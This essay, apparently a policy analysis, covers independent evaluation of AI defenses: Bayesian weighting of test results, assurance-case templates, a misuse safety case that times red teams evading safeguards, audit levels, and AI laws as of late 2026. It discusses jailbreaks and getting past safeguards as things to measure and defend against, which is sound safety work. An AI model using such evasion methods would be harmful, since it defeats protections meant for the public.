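Suppose, for illustration, that 20% of proposed defenses are robust, and that authors' tests pass 95% of the robust ones and 90% of the others. Out of 1,000 defenses, 200 are robust, and 190 of those pass. Of the 800 that aren't robust, 720 pass. So 190 of the 910 passing defenses are robust, which means that a pass raises the probability that a defense is robust from 20% to only about 21%.

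If an independent test also passes 95% of robust defenses but only 15% of the others, 190 robust defenses and 120 others pass. A pass then raises the probability that a defense is robust from 20% to about 61%. That is a big improvement, but nearly four in ten of the defenses that pass are still not robust.

The starting probability matters a lot:

| Robust before testing | After a pass in the authors' test | After a pass in the independent test |
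|---|---|---|
| 5% | 5% | 25% |
| 20% | 21% | 61% |
| 50% | 51% | 86% |
| 80% | 81% | 96% |

A reviewer might reasonably take a starting probability from near the bottom of this table for a variant of adversarial training with a modest claim, and from near the top for an untried mechanism. In every row, a pass on the authors' test barely raises the probability that the defense is robust. If the test passed only half of the defenses that aren't robust, a pass would raise a starting probability of 20% to 32%. A pass would raise it to 50% only if the test passed fewer than a quarter of them.

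The weight a test result deserves depends on the ratio of the pass rate for good systems to the pass rate for bad ones. This ratio is about 1.06 for the authors' test and 6.3 for the independent one. Bloomfield and Rushby recommend judging evidence by the logarithm of this ratio, which is zero when a test can't tell good systems from bad. In base 10, the logarithm is 0.02 for the authors' test and 0.80 for the independent one.

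Their own example, which also uses invented numbers, shows how a high starting probability can hide how weak a test is. They assume that about 98.5% of systems are correct before testing. The test passes 98.5% of correct systems but also 33% of incorrect ones, and a system that passes is 99.5% likely to be correct. Most of that confidence was there before the test. If only 20% of systems were correct to begin with, passing the same test would raise the probability to just 43%.

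In the illustrative figures, 5% of robust defenses fail the test, which could happen if an attack broke the rules. Once someone has ruled that out, a failed test shows that the claim is false for that test set, whatever the starting probability.

### Two evaluators who think alike

Suppose a second independent evaluator with the same pass rates also fails to break the defense. If the two make their mistakes independently, about 2% of the defenses that aren't robust will pass both evaluations (0.15 × 0.15), and the probability that the defense is robust rises from 61% to about 91%.

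If the second evaluator only reruns the first one's attack, the second pass is certain and the probability that the defense is robust stays at 61%. Most real pairs of evaluators are probably somewhere between this and full independence. Suppose both learned from the same papers, so that the second passes 60% of the non-robust defenses that the first passed, instead of 15%. The probability then rises to only 71%. An evaluator with a different background may therefore add more than a slightly better one who works in the same way as the first.

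Bloomfield and Rushby treat overlapping evidence similarly. In their example, testing supports a claim with 95% confidence and another kind of analysis supports it with 90%. If the two are independent, the remaining doubts of 5% and 10% multiply to 0.5%, and confidence rises to 99.5%. If the analysis addresses only doubts that testing has already removed, confidence stays at 95%. Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues advise against assuming that failures are independent and recommend measuring how often they coincide. For robustness, an evaluator could do this by recording which planted weaknesses each team misses.

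### Why not subtract the typical gap?

Subtracting the average fall under independent testing from the authors' number would be simpler, but it would be inaccurate for most of the defenses in Croce and Hein's comparison. The average fall there was 10.6 points, but the falls form two groups and hardly any is close to that average.

The table applies the discount to three of their CIFAR-10 models, using the example's requirement of at least 50% robust accuracy:

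| Designers of the model | Reported (%) | After the discount (%) | Re-measured (%) | Decision based on the discount |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carmon and colleagues | 62.5 | 51.9 | 59.53 | Accepts, as the new test would |
| Rice and colleagues | 58 | 47.4 | 53.42 | Rejects a model that passed |
| Zhang and Xu | 68.7 | 58.1 | 36.45 | Accepts a model that failed |

The discount is too large for the conventional models and far too small for the one that collapsed. It also can't correct the ranking, because it subtracts the same amount from every figure. Zhang and Xu's model would still look like the best of the three.

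Other fixed discounts don't solve the problem. Subtracting the median fall of 3.9 points would suit most models but give almost no protection against a collapse. If the discount were large enough to cover the worst collapse, about 64 points, every defense in the table would be rejected.

A correction can work when it addresses a specific defect whose size someone can estimate. Kläs, Jöckel and colleagues (2022), in *Integrating Testing and Operation-related Quantitative Evidences in Assurance Cases to Argue Safety*, give the example of a component that recognizes stop signs on German roads. It may miss a sign without warning at most 0.2% of the time. The test images all come from Germany, but the car might cross into France, or the design of the signs might change. Kläs and colleagues suppose that 0.05% of uses fall outside the tested conditions and assume the worst, that the component always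 fails there. If p is the failure rate within the tested conditions, the total is at most

p · (1 − 0.0005) + 0.0005.

To keep this below 0.2%, the test has to show that p is no more than about 0.15%.

This correction makes sense because the same car will drive on both kinds of road, so the combined figure describes its failure rate. But for any one defense, the designers' attack either missed a serious weakness or didn't, and averaging over the two possibilities gives a robustness figure that fits neither. A reviewer would do better to find out which is true. A new mechanism, an attack that misses planted weaknesses, or random changes that succeed more often than gradient-based ones would suggest that the reported figure may fall sharply under independent evaluation.

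### What AMLAS requires

Existing templates for assurance cases cover who produced the evidence, though not always in a way that suits evidence about attacks. *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues, 2021) sets out a six-stage process for building a safety case for a machine learning component. In the fifth stage, verification, engineers test whether the trained model meets its safety requirements on data the developers haven't seen.

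AMLAS requires verification to be "sufficiently independent" of development. Engineers must keep a log showing how they achieved this, and the argument template includes a separate claim about independence that cites the log. The source of the evidence is therefore an explicit part of the case, and a reviewer can challenge it. An explanatory note adds that independence should be proportionate to how critical the model is, and that it may require separate teams or organizations. But notes in AMLAS only clarify the requirements, so a company could follow the guidance without using an outside evaluator.

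AMLAS describes its safeguards for data in the most detail. Keeping the test images secret prevents developers from tuning the model to them. This helps when measuring ordinary accuracy, but much less when measuring robustness to attacks, because a weak attack will overstate robustness on new images too. AMLAS mostly uses "robustness" to mean that a model keeps working despite noise or adverse conditions, such as dirt on a camera lens. Hawkins and colleagues also doubt the practical value of guarantees about small pixel changes, which are weak evidence of how a model will perform in rain.

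*Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance* (Dong, Huang and colleagues, 2021) combines robustness evidence with an estimate of how often each kind of input will occur, to get the probability that the model misclassifies a random input. This method suits accidents well but is less suitable for attacks, because an attacker will choose inputs that are rare in normal use.

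### A safety case that includes the attackers

*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025), written by a team that included AISI researchers, deals directly with attackers. It describes a hypothetical developer whose AI assistant could help a novice cause large-scale harm. The developer wants to argue that its safeguards keep the added risk below a threshold. A red team of testers tries to get past the safeguards and obtain answers to a set of harmful requests, and the developer records how much time each tester spends and how many requests succeed.

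Those times feed into a model of risk. Let r be the number of requests a novice has completed, Q the number completed per day without safeguards, and E(r) the time needed to evade the safeguards for all r requests. If p(t) is the probability of success after t days, then

p_with safeguards(r/Q + E(r)) = p_without safeguards(r/Q).

In other words, the novice can reach the same probability of success but needs E(r) extra days. Some novices will give up first. The yearly risk is

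a · D · ∫ p(t) f(t) dt,

where a is the number of attempts per year, D is the damage from a success, and f(t) describes how long novices persist. The developer calculates this with the safeguarded assistant and with no assistant at all, and the difference is the risk that the assistant adds.

A weak red team can make the estimated risk too low, as a simplified example with made-up numbers shows. Suppose novices make ten attempts a year, and each attempt needs 60 requests at two a day, which takes 30 days without safeguards. Anyone who finishes has a 1% chance of success, and anyone who stops early has none. The red team takes 40 days to evade the safeguards, so an attempt would take 70 days. If one novice in ten persists that long, the expected number of successes is 0.01 a year. Now suppose a better red team would have needed only five days, so an attempt would take 35 days. If half of the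 novices persist that long, the expected number is 0.05 a year, five times as high.

Clymer and colleagues therefore include an explicit claim that the testers are more skilled on average than the novices, have comparable resources and are well motivated. Part of the evidence is that the developer hires contractors with a record of evading safeguards, pays them well for each success, and gives them at least as much information as a real attacker would have. Testers should not own shares in the developer, because shareholders might prefer not to delay a release. The developer also must not train the safeguards on the testers' attacks, except through the same rapid repairs it uses after release.

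Paying contractors for successful attacks improves on testing by a defense's designers, who gain nothing from breaking it. But the developer recruits and pays the contractors, can dismiss them, and adjusts their results before using them. A public bounty program brings in other attackers, but no claim in the argument requires an outsider to choose or supervise the red team. A reviewer could add "the developer controls the red team" as an undercutting defeater.

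Clymer and colleagues also don't treat one test as permanent evidence. The developer keeps testing after release and has to fix the safeguards or restrict access within a month of learning that the risk will exceed the threshold. In a simulation with example settings, the risk took three months to cross the threshold after a universal jailbreak appeared, so a month was fast enough. A month would be too slow for a harm that someone could cause in a few days. Clymer and colleagues call their risk model a toy with highly uncertain inputs, and AISI's *Making safeguard evaluations actionable* presents the case as only one possible approach.

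### Are the probabilities false precision?

Critics doubt that anyone should put probabilities on an assurance case. Graydon and Holloway examined 12 methods for calculating confidence and found that nine gave implausible results in some examples (*An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments*, NASA report, 2016; journal version, 2017).

In one example, a system had 21 hazards. The evidence that the engineers had dealt with one of them was very poor, but the method still rated the argument acceptable because the evidence about the other 20 was good. When Graydon and Holloway described 19 of the well-handled hazards as a single hazard, without changing the system or the evidence, the score for sufficient support fell from 0.765 to 0.079.

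One method rates a list of hazards partly by whether someone other than its author checked it. Graydon and Holloway also imagine the list being written by one engineer and checked by another, working independently. Both have records of their training, but both are known to be hopelessly incompetent. The method could still rate the list as highly trustworthy. An assurance case would have the same flaw if independence were its only test of an evaluator.

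They also object that nobody has reliable data for the calculations, and that people may trust a precise-looking result too much. The supporting evidence they found was thin, and included an experiment with 31 students and a survey of 21 safety experts. They want proponents to show that different assessors get similar results, that harmless differences in how the argument is written don't change the answer much, and that low confidence goes with more accidents.

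Bloomfield and Rushby reply that many of the strange results come from using a calculation to judge whether an argument is sound. They would check the logic and resolve the defeaters first, so an argument with one very weak part would never reach the calculation. They add that words can mislead as badly as numbers. Officials interpreted "fair chance" differently before the Bay of Pigs invasion, which contributed to its failure. But they acknowledge that numbers can also mislead, as when managers relied on overconfident risk figures before the Challenger disaster.

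This reply addresses the 21-hazard example better than it addresses the complaint about data. Even with agreed inputs, the result depends heavily on how the parts of an argument relate to one another. In an example from Bloomfield and Rushby, confidence in three supporting claims is 90%, 85% and 80%, and confidence in the conclusion ranges from 55% to 99.7% depending on how the claims are related.

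Their method can also have the odd result that adding favorable evidence reduces confidence. In the earlier example, testing gave 95% confidence, and a second, independent kind of evidence raised it to 99.5%. If an assessor is only 90% sure that the two are independent enough, Bloomfield and Rushby multiply 99.5% by 90% and get 89.5%, which is less than the 95% from testing alone.

Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, estimated numerical confidence for a small part of a case about cyberattacks. To be 95% confident in the conclusion, they needed 99.3% confidence in each of its seven components, which they thought would be very hard to achieve. They still found that estimating the numbers helped improve the case. They also recommend that people outside the developer search the case for defeaters, since developers have blind spots about their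 own systems.

The critics are right that the Bayesian example doesn't justify writing "21% confidence" in an assurance case. But its main lesson, that passing a test is weak evidence if nearly all bad defenses pass as well as nearly all good ones, holds under any reasonable starting assumption and doesn't need precise inputs. A reviewer can ask for relevant facts, such as how often the designers' attack finds planted weaknesses, without combining them into one figure.

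### How much depends on the number

The weight a reviewer can afford to put on an author's number also depends on what would happen if it were wrong. Bloomfield and Rushby express this as

R = P · R_right + (1 − P) · R_wrong,

where P is the probability that the argument is correct and the other two terms are the risks if it is right or wrong.

Suppose, again only for illustration, that a system would suffer one serious incident a year if its defense worked as claimed and 20 if it didn't. With P at 21%, the expected number is about 16 a year. Independent testing that raises P to 61% lowers the expected number to about 8.4. If the company instead adds a backup that limits the damage to two incidents a year when the defense fails, the expected number is about 1.8 with P still at 21%. For a defense that nobody outside has tested, relying on it less may do more good than collecting more evidence.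 The backup would need evidence of its own, and an attacker might be able to defeat both the defense and the backup.

### What the author's number is still good for

An author's number can be enough to reject a defense. If a system needs 70% robust accuracy and the designers report 60%, an outside evaluation is usually unnecessary, because a better attack can only lower the figure. Designers' reports of serious weaknesses in their own defenses are also credible, particularly if they publish the altered images that expose those weaknesses.

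Reporting a number also commits the designers to a specific claim. Outsiders can try to refute a statement such as "60% on these 1,000 images, with this checkpoint and a budget of 8/255". Without such a statement, the designers could respond to each successful attack by saying they had meant a different version or a smaller budget.

The designers' results can save outside testers a lot of work. The testers can start with the most successful attack, run it for longer, and concentrate on the images that the model still classified correctly. If the designers also describe what they tried and why they think it failed, the testers can look for attacks that the explanation doesn't rule out.

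## Should independent evaluation be required, and what do AI rules require now?

An assurance case should have to include an independent evaluation when it relies on a defense whose failure could cause severe or irreversible harm. For most other defenses, the burden of a requirement would outweigh its benefit. Current AI rules require much less. Most let developers test their own systems, and those that require an outside reviewer often have the reviewer check whether the company followed its own procedures rather than attack its defenses.

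### The case for requiring auditors

In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) argue that the companies building the most capable AI systems need outside auditors who can see confidential information. They write that companies "checking their own homework" have a poor record in other industries. Publishing more wouldn't solve the problem, because many details of a system's security have to stay secret and take an expert to interpret. Some of the contributors work for organizations that evaluate AI systems, including METR and Apollo Research, which would probably gain work if audits were required. That interest is worth allowing for, as is a defense designer's interest in a high score.

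The proposal has four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which describe how much confidence an audit of a company can provide. The auditor's access grows from each level to the next:

| Level | Access | What the auditor still takes on trust | Feasible when (January 2026 estimate) |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 (limited) | Queries to several versions of the system, with filters on or off, and a little internal information | Most of what the company says about its training and practices | Already |
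| AAL-2 (moderate) | Also some of the model's internals, samples of logs, the safety case and staff interviews | That the samples are representative and the company isn't actively deceiving the auditor | Early to mid-2026, with investment |
| AAL-3 (high) | Also the full internals of every model, the training data and continuous monitoring | That the monitoring works and at least one auditor is honest and competent | Uncertain, possibly early 2027 |
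| AAL-4 (very high) | Also tamper-evident records, hardware inspections and unannounced visits | Very little, mainly that nobody has an entirely new way to evade the checks | Uncertain, possibly late 2027 |

At AAL-1, an auditor typically spends a few weeks on one system, running private tests for dangerous abilities and making limited attempts to break the safeguards. The audit provides little information about the company's other models. At AAL-2, the auditor spends months and attacks the safeguards much more extensively. The auditor also repeats a sample of the company's own tests, which can expose cherry-picked results, and checks that the audited model is the one customers use.

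An AAL-3 audit runs for years, and someone other than the audited company has to fund it. AAL-4 is meant to catch a company that is trying hard to deceive its auditors. Brundage and colleagues think governments might one day need it to verify a safety agreement between the United States and China. In January 2026, they considered AAL-3 and AAL-4 not yet feasible. They recommended AAL-1 as a minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced companies.

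These levels only partly suit claims about robustness. Higher levels mostly reduce how much the auditor must trust the company, but designers usually overestimate their defenses because they test them with weak attacks, rather than because they lie. An auditor who can read every log and weight may still not think of the attack that breaks a safeguard. Brundage and colleagues accept that weaknesses unknown to the whole industry could survive an AAL-3 audit. An assurance case that cites one of these levels should therefore also state how many hours skilled people spent attacking the defense, and how often their attacks found planted weaknesses.

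### A more flexible standard

The AI Security Institute's *Principles for safeguard evaluation* advise on safeguards against misuse and leave developers more choice. A developer states what its safeguards must prevent and who might try to get past them, lists the safeguards, and gathers evidence that they work. It then plans regular reassessments and decides whether the evidence and the plan are sufficient. The institute recommends that third parties either gather the evidence, for example as a hired red team, or assess the developer's own evidence.

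The two options can give very different results. In the earlier worked example, an outsider who assessed the designers' evidence could confirm their figure of 60%, while one who gathered new evidence would find that the true figure was at most 32%.

Assessors can still catch many problems if they have the designers' model and attack code. They can plant weaknesses in the model, as Zimmermann and colleagues did, and check whether the attack finds them, without inventing a better attack. AISI's second option is reasonable if assessors can run such checks and reject the evidence. Assessors who receive only a written summary can spot an impossible number, as with Sabre, but will rarely notice a weak attack.

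### Objections to a requirement

The hardest objection to answer is that there are too few skilled evaluators. A law can create demand for them much faster than anyone can train them. Brundage and colleagues list rapid growth without a loss of quality among their most urgent problems. Fathom, an organization that supports independent verification of AI, wants a competitive market of verifiers. Demand would probably attract more people, but competition can reward lenient verifiers. Drimer and colleagues believed this had happened among the laboratories that tested payment terminals.

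A narrow requirement would help more. If Carlini is right that hundreds of researchers could do this work, there are enough to evaluate the most dangerous systems, though not every defense a company uses. Lawmakers can also delay the requirement until evaluators are available. The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a federal bill whose text Representative Lori Trahan's office has published, would give the largest developers at least a year to hire a verifier after the government licensed the first one able to take on a client.

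Confidentiality is also a problem, but other industries have ways to handle it, such as having auditors work on the company's premises under a nondisclosure agreement. Anthropic says it is giving "employee-like access" to a team from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. Software can also let a company and an evaluator keep their material secret from each other during a test, although Brundage and colleagues note that trials have covered only small systems that aren't in commercial use.

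Some of these protections would weaken an evaluation. The FRONTIER Act would let companies restrict note-taking and copying by the auditors who check their compliance. Someone reviewing documents could work under those restrictions, but they would seriously hinder someone developing an attack over several weeks. The bill sensibly requires its licensed verifiers to report any material limits on their access. Evaluators also need some secrecy, because a developer that can watch the tests can prepare its safeguards for those particular attacks and get a better result next time without being more robust.

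The cost of an audit matters most to small developers. Brundage and colleagues estimate, very roughly, that an AAL-1 audit would cost $300,000–$600,000 and an AAL-2 audit $1 million or more. The two highest levels could cost several million dollars a year. A $1 million audit would take 0.2% of a company's revenue if it earns $500 million a year, but half if it earns $2 million. The usual answer is to exempt small companies, but revenue is a poor guide to potential harm. A small team could publish a model with dangerous knowledge of biology and a safeguard that anyone can remove. A rule based on potential harm would cover that team, and public money could perhaps pay for the evaluation.

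An audit that takes months could also delay a useful product or an urgent repair. When someone reports a jailbreak, the developer should be able to fix it immediately and have outsiders test the fix afterward. With a new product, the company knows about the release months ahead and can let evaluators start early. A delay is easiest to justify before a developer publishes a model's weights, since it can't repair or recall the copies later.

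The last objection is that a certificate can remain in force after the system it describes has changed. Relaxing a filter or giving a model a new tool can make misuse easier even if the weights stay the same. Brundage and colleagues want each audit finding to list the conditions under which it holds and to lapse automatically when an important one changes. They propose reviewing slow-changing matters such as management once or twice a year, testing again after major changes, and monitoring the system's behavior continuously.

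Monitoring can include rerunning old attacks after every update to check whether a known weakness has returned, but someone would still have to look for new ones. AI agents that the developer doesn't control could make that search cheaper.

### Possible substitutes

Designers could publish everything and leave the testing to anyone who is interested. This takes little effort, and it has exposed weak defenses such as Sabre. But nobody is obliged to test a defense, so if no one reports a break, readers can't tell whether the defense withstood attacks or nobody tried to break it. Full publication is also unwise when the details of a safeguard would help attackers.

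Bounties pay only for successful attacks, so participants have a reason to try and gain nothing by being lenient. The strength of the evidence from an unclaimed bounty depends partly on the size of the prize. Suppose a skilled attacker could earn $200 an hour elsewhere and sees a 25% chance of winning a $40,000 prize. The expected winnings are $10,000, enough to justify 50 hours of work. A criminal who expects to make millions would keep going much longer. Because an unclaimed prize is no evidence of robustness if nobody tried to win it, organizers should also record how many people took part and how long they spent.

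Designers and critics could also test a defense together. Before starting, they would agree on the threat model, the exact version to test and what counts as a break, and commit to publishing the results. This could have prevented much of the dispute over Sabre. Working with the designers would save the critics time, but it might also lead them to adopt the designers' assumptions about where the defense is strong. To reduce that risk, the critics could plan their first attacks before hearing why the designers think the defense works.

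Of the substitutes, only a mathematical guarantee removes the need to search for attacks. But the proof may contain a mistake, or the code may differ from the system the proof describes, for example by rounding numbers that the proof treats as exact. Someone other than the designers should therefore check the proof and the code. A checker can go through every step of a proof, which makes this more manageable than searching for attacks, since nobody can try them all.

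However, guarantees cover only changes within the stated budget. Proving that a chatbot will never help a user build a weapon would first require a precise definition of "help".

### Matching the evaluator to the harm

The four levels in IEC 61508, called Safety Integrity Levels, determine which safety measures developers should take and how independent the assessor must be. Adler and Klaes (2022), in *Assurance Cases as Foundation Stone for Auditing AI-enabled and Autonomous Systems*, argue that this approach is hard to apply to machine learning. At the strictest level, a function should fail between once in 10,000 and once in 100,000 times it is needed. Trained models commonly misclassify between one in ten and one in 1,000 inputs, even after developers take many of the usual precautions. A classifier with 60% robust accuracy fails on 40% of inputs under attack, which is 4,000 times the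 highest failure rate the strictest level allows.

Instead of following a fixed list of measures, developers would use an assurance case to argue that the measures they chose are sufficient for the particular system. A rule on independent evaluation could leave them that freedom and specify only who has to attack the defense, and how thoroughly:

| Harm if the defense fails | Who evaluates it | What the evaluation includes |
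|---|---|---|
| Minor and easy to reverse | The designers | Standard attacks, a test with planted weaknesses, and a public release where that is safe |
| Serious, but limited to a few people at a time | People outside the design team, or another organization if the defense uses a new mechanism | Attacks designed for this defense, with a record of the effort |
| Many deaths, or severe damage that nobody can undo | An outside organization that the developer neither chooses nor pays directly | The same, repeated after major changes, with checks on the evaluators' work |

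The last row borrows its rules on choosing, paying and checking evaluators from the Gujarat experiment.

The duty to obtain an independent evaluation should fall on whoever relies on the defense in an assurance case, not on the researchers who invented it. A student who publishes a new defense would not have to hire an evaluator, but a carmaker that used it to protect a traffic-sign reader would. The harm considered should be what remains after accounting for other protections, so a developer could move to a less demanding row by adding a backup, if it had good evidence that the backup worked.

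A spam filter normally belongs in the first row. Its robustness matters because spammers attack it constantly, but a failure usually results in more junk mail. Users soon notice, and the operator can restore an earlier version.

Suppose an outside evaluation of the filter costs $300,000 and has a 50% chance of revealing a serious weakness that the operator would otherwise miss. The evaluation is worth buying only if the weakness would cause more than $600,000 in damage. Damage on that scale is plausible for a giant email provider but not for most companies. A filter that is a bank's main protection against fraudulent messages would belong in the second row.

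A safeguard that stops a chatbot from helping someone make a biological weapon belongs in the last row. Waiting for a real attack to reveal its weaknesses would be reckless. If a disaster would cause $1 billion in damage, a $1 million evaluation pays for itself if it lowers the chance of that disaster by 0.1 percentage points.

This case also shows that the rule needs to cover what happens after an evaluation. Given AISI's record of finding universal jailbreaks, developers might never be able to release a capable model if they had to prove it had none. But if they only had to have the model evaluated, they could release it however badly it did.

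A workable condition between those two would require evaluators to report how much skilled work a jailbreak took, and the developer to show that its other protections kept the remaining risk acceptable. Clymer and colleagues make roughly this kind of argument in their safety case. The public should see the evaluators' conclusions, but only the developer and the authority should see the working jailbreaks.

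### What the law requires in December 2026

Few AI rules come close to requiring an outsider to attack a defense:

| Rule | Status | Must an outsider attack the defense? |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Applies from December 2027 or August 2028 | Usually not, because most developers can assess themselves |
| EU code of practice, general-purpose models with systemic risk | Voluntary | Outsiders test the model, with exceptions |
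| California's SB 53 | In force | No, the developer describes its use of outsiders |
| New York's RAISE Act | Takes effect in January 2027 | No, the developer describes its use of outsiders |
| Illinois's SB 315 | Audits start in January 2028 | No, an auditor checks compliance |
| FRONTIER Act | Federal bill | An outsider assesses the safeguards, but the bill doesn't specify an attack |
| Anthropic's draft | Proposal to Congress | An outsider assesses the model, without official standards |

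Article 15 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants, to be appropriately accurate, robust and secure. It names data poisoning and adversarial examples among the threats that developers must address where appropriate. But it sets no minimum robust accuracy and doesn't specify who should run the attacks that test a system. Owotogbe and colleagues note that a company that breaches its obligations can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

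Article 43 of the EU AI Act, as adopted in 2024, determines who checks compliance. For most of the uses that the Act lists as high-risk, including hiring and education, developers assess their own systems. Biometric systems need an outside assessor, called a notified body, unless the developer has fully applied official standards and chooses to do the assessment itself. AI in a product such as a medical device goes through that product's usual approval process, which may involve an outside body. Under the Act's own procedure, a notified body starts with the developer's documents. It can ask for more tests and must run its own if the developer's tests don't satisfy it, so it may attack the system itself but doesn't always have to.

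These requirements were due to apply from August 2, 2026. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* reports that an amending regulation, in force since July 27, delayed them. Leaseurope's *New application dates high risk AI system rules* gives the new dates as December 2, 2027 for stand-alone systems and August 2, 2028 for systems built into products.

The Act's separate rules for general-purpose models require developers to carry out adversarial testing if a model poses what the Act calls systemic risk, but developers can do the testing themselves. Companies that sign the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, also agree to have qualified independent evaluators test these models. They can skip this step if the model is at least as safe as a similar one that has already met the code's standards, or if they have made reasonable efforts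 to find a qualified evaluator and failed. The code comes closest to requiring an outside attack because the evaluators work on the model itself, not just the company's report. However, the exception for failed searches could leave a model with no outside test.

In the United States, California's SB 53, which took effect on January 1, 2026, was the first state law to make large AI developers publish their safety plans, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Reveals California AI Safety Law Compliance Plan* (2025). Developers have to describe how they use third parties to assess catastrophic risks and the protections against them, but they don't have to hire any. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, is similar. It originally required audits, but that requirement was dropped after months of negotiations under heavy industry influence, according to NYU Stern Center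 for Business and Human Rights' *Show Your Work* (2026).

Illinois became the first state to require outside audits when Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315 on July 6, 2026. From January 1, 2028, companies with annual revenue above $500 million that develop the largest models must hire an independent auditor every year. Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026), in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, explain that the auditor needs technical expertise in the safety of these models. But the auditor's job is to report whether the company has substantially complied with the law and to assess its internal controls. If a company promises to test its safeguards before each release, the auditor can confirm that the tests took place without trying any jailbreaks. The audit should therefore reveal whether a company skipped its tests, but could easily miss that the tests were weak.

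The FRONTIER Act would go further. It went to two House committees on July 23, 2026, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026), and was still before Congress in October. Under the bill's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), also from Trahan's office, a developer's duties would depend on its revenue and on its AI development spending over the previous 36 months. Developers with revenue above $50 million and spending of at least $1 billion would need a yearly compliance audit much like Illinois's. Those with revenue above $5 billion and spending of at least $10 billion would also need a verifier licensed by the Commerce Department.

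The verifier would judge whether the company's safeguards were adequate, as well as whether it had followed its own plan. At least every six months, the verifier would report to the government and the company at the same time, so the company couldn't hold back a bad report. The verifier would have access to the company's systems, but the bill doesn't list attack results among the things a report must contain. The bill would also override state requirements of this kind, including those in California, New York and Illinois. OpenAI supports the bill, according to CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models*.

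Anthropic has circulated its own draft bill in Congress, and Politico published the draft on October 16. Under the draft, evaluators would register with the Commerce Department, check companies' models, and report any imminent risk within 72 hours (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*). Companies could pay their evaluators as long as the payment didn't depend on the result. The FRONTIER Act has the same condition for its compliance auditors but doesn't stop a company from hiring a more lenient auditor the following year.

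Hashim (2026) writes in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* that under Anthropic's draft bill, evaluators would need no license and could certify themselves, and the Commerce Department could never set standards for them. Hashim quotes Charlie Bullock of LawAI, who expects auditors to compete to offer "the least bothersome audits" at the lowest price. An evaluator who made only a token attempt to break a model's safeguards could apparently still meet the draft's terms. After the criticism, Anthropic said it would revise the draft's wording on state laws and suggested that future proposals would address some of the other complaints.

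Licensing under the FRONTIER Act would guard against incompetent evaluators only if applicants had to show they can find weaknesses in a defense. The bill leaves the licensing criteria to regulations that the Commerce Department would have 180 days to write.
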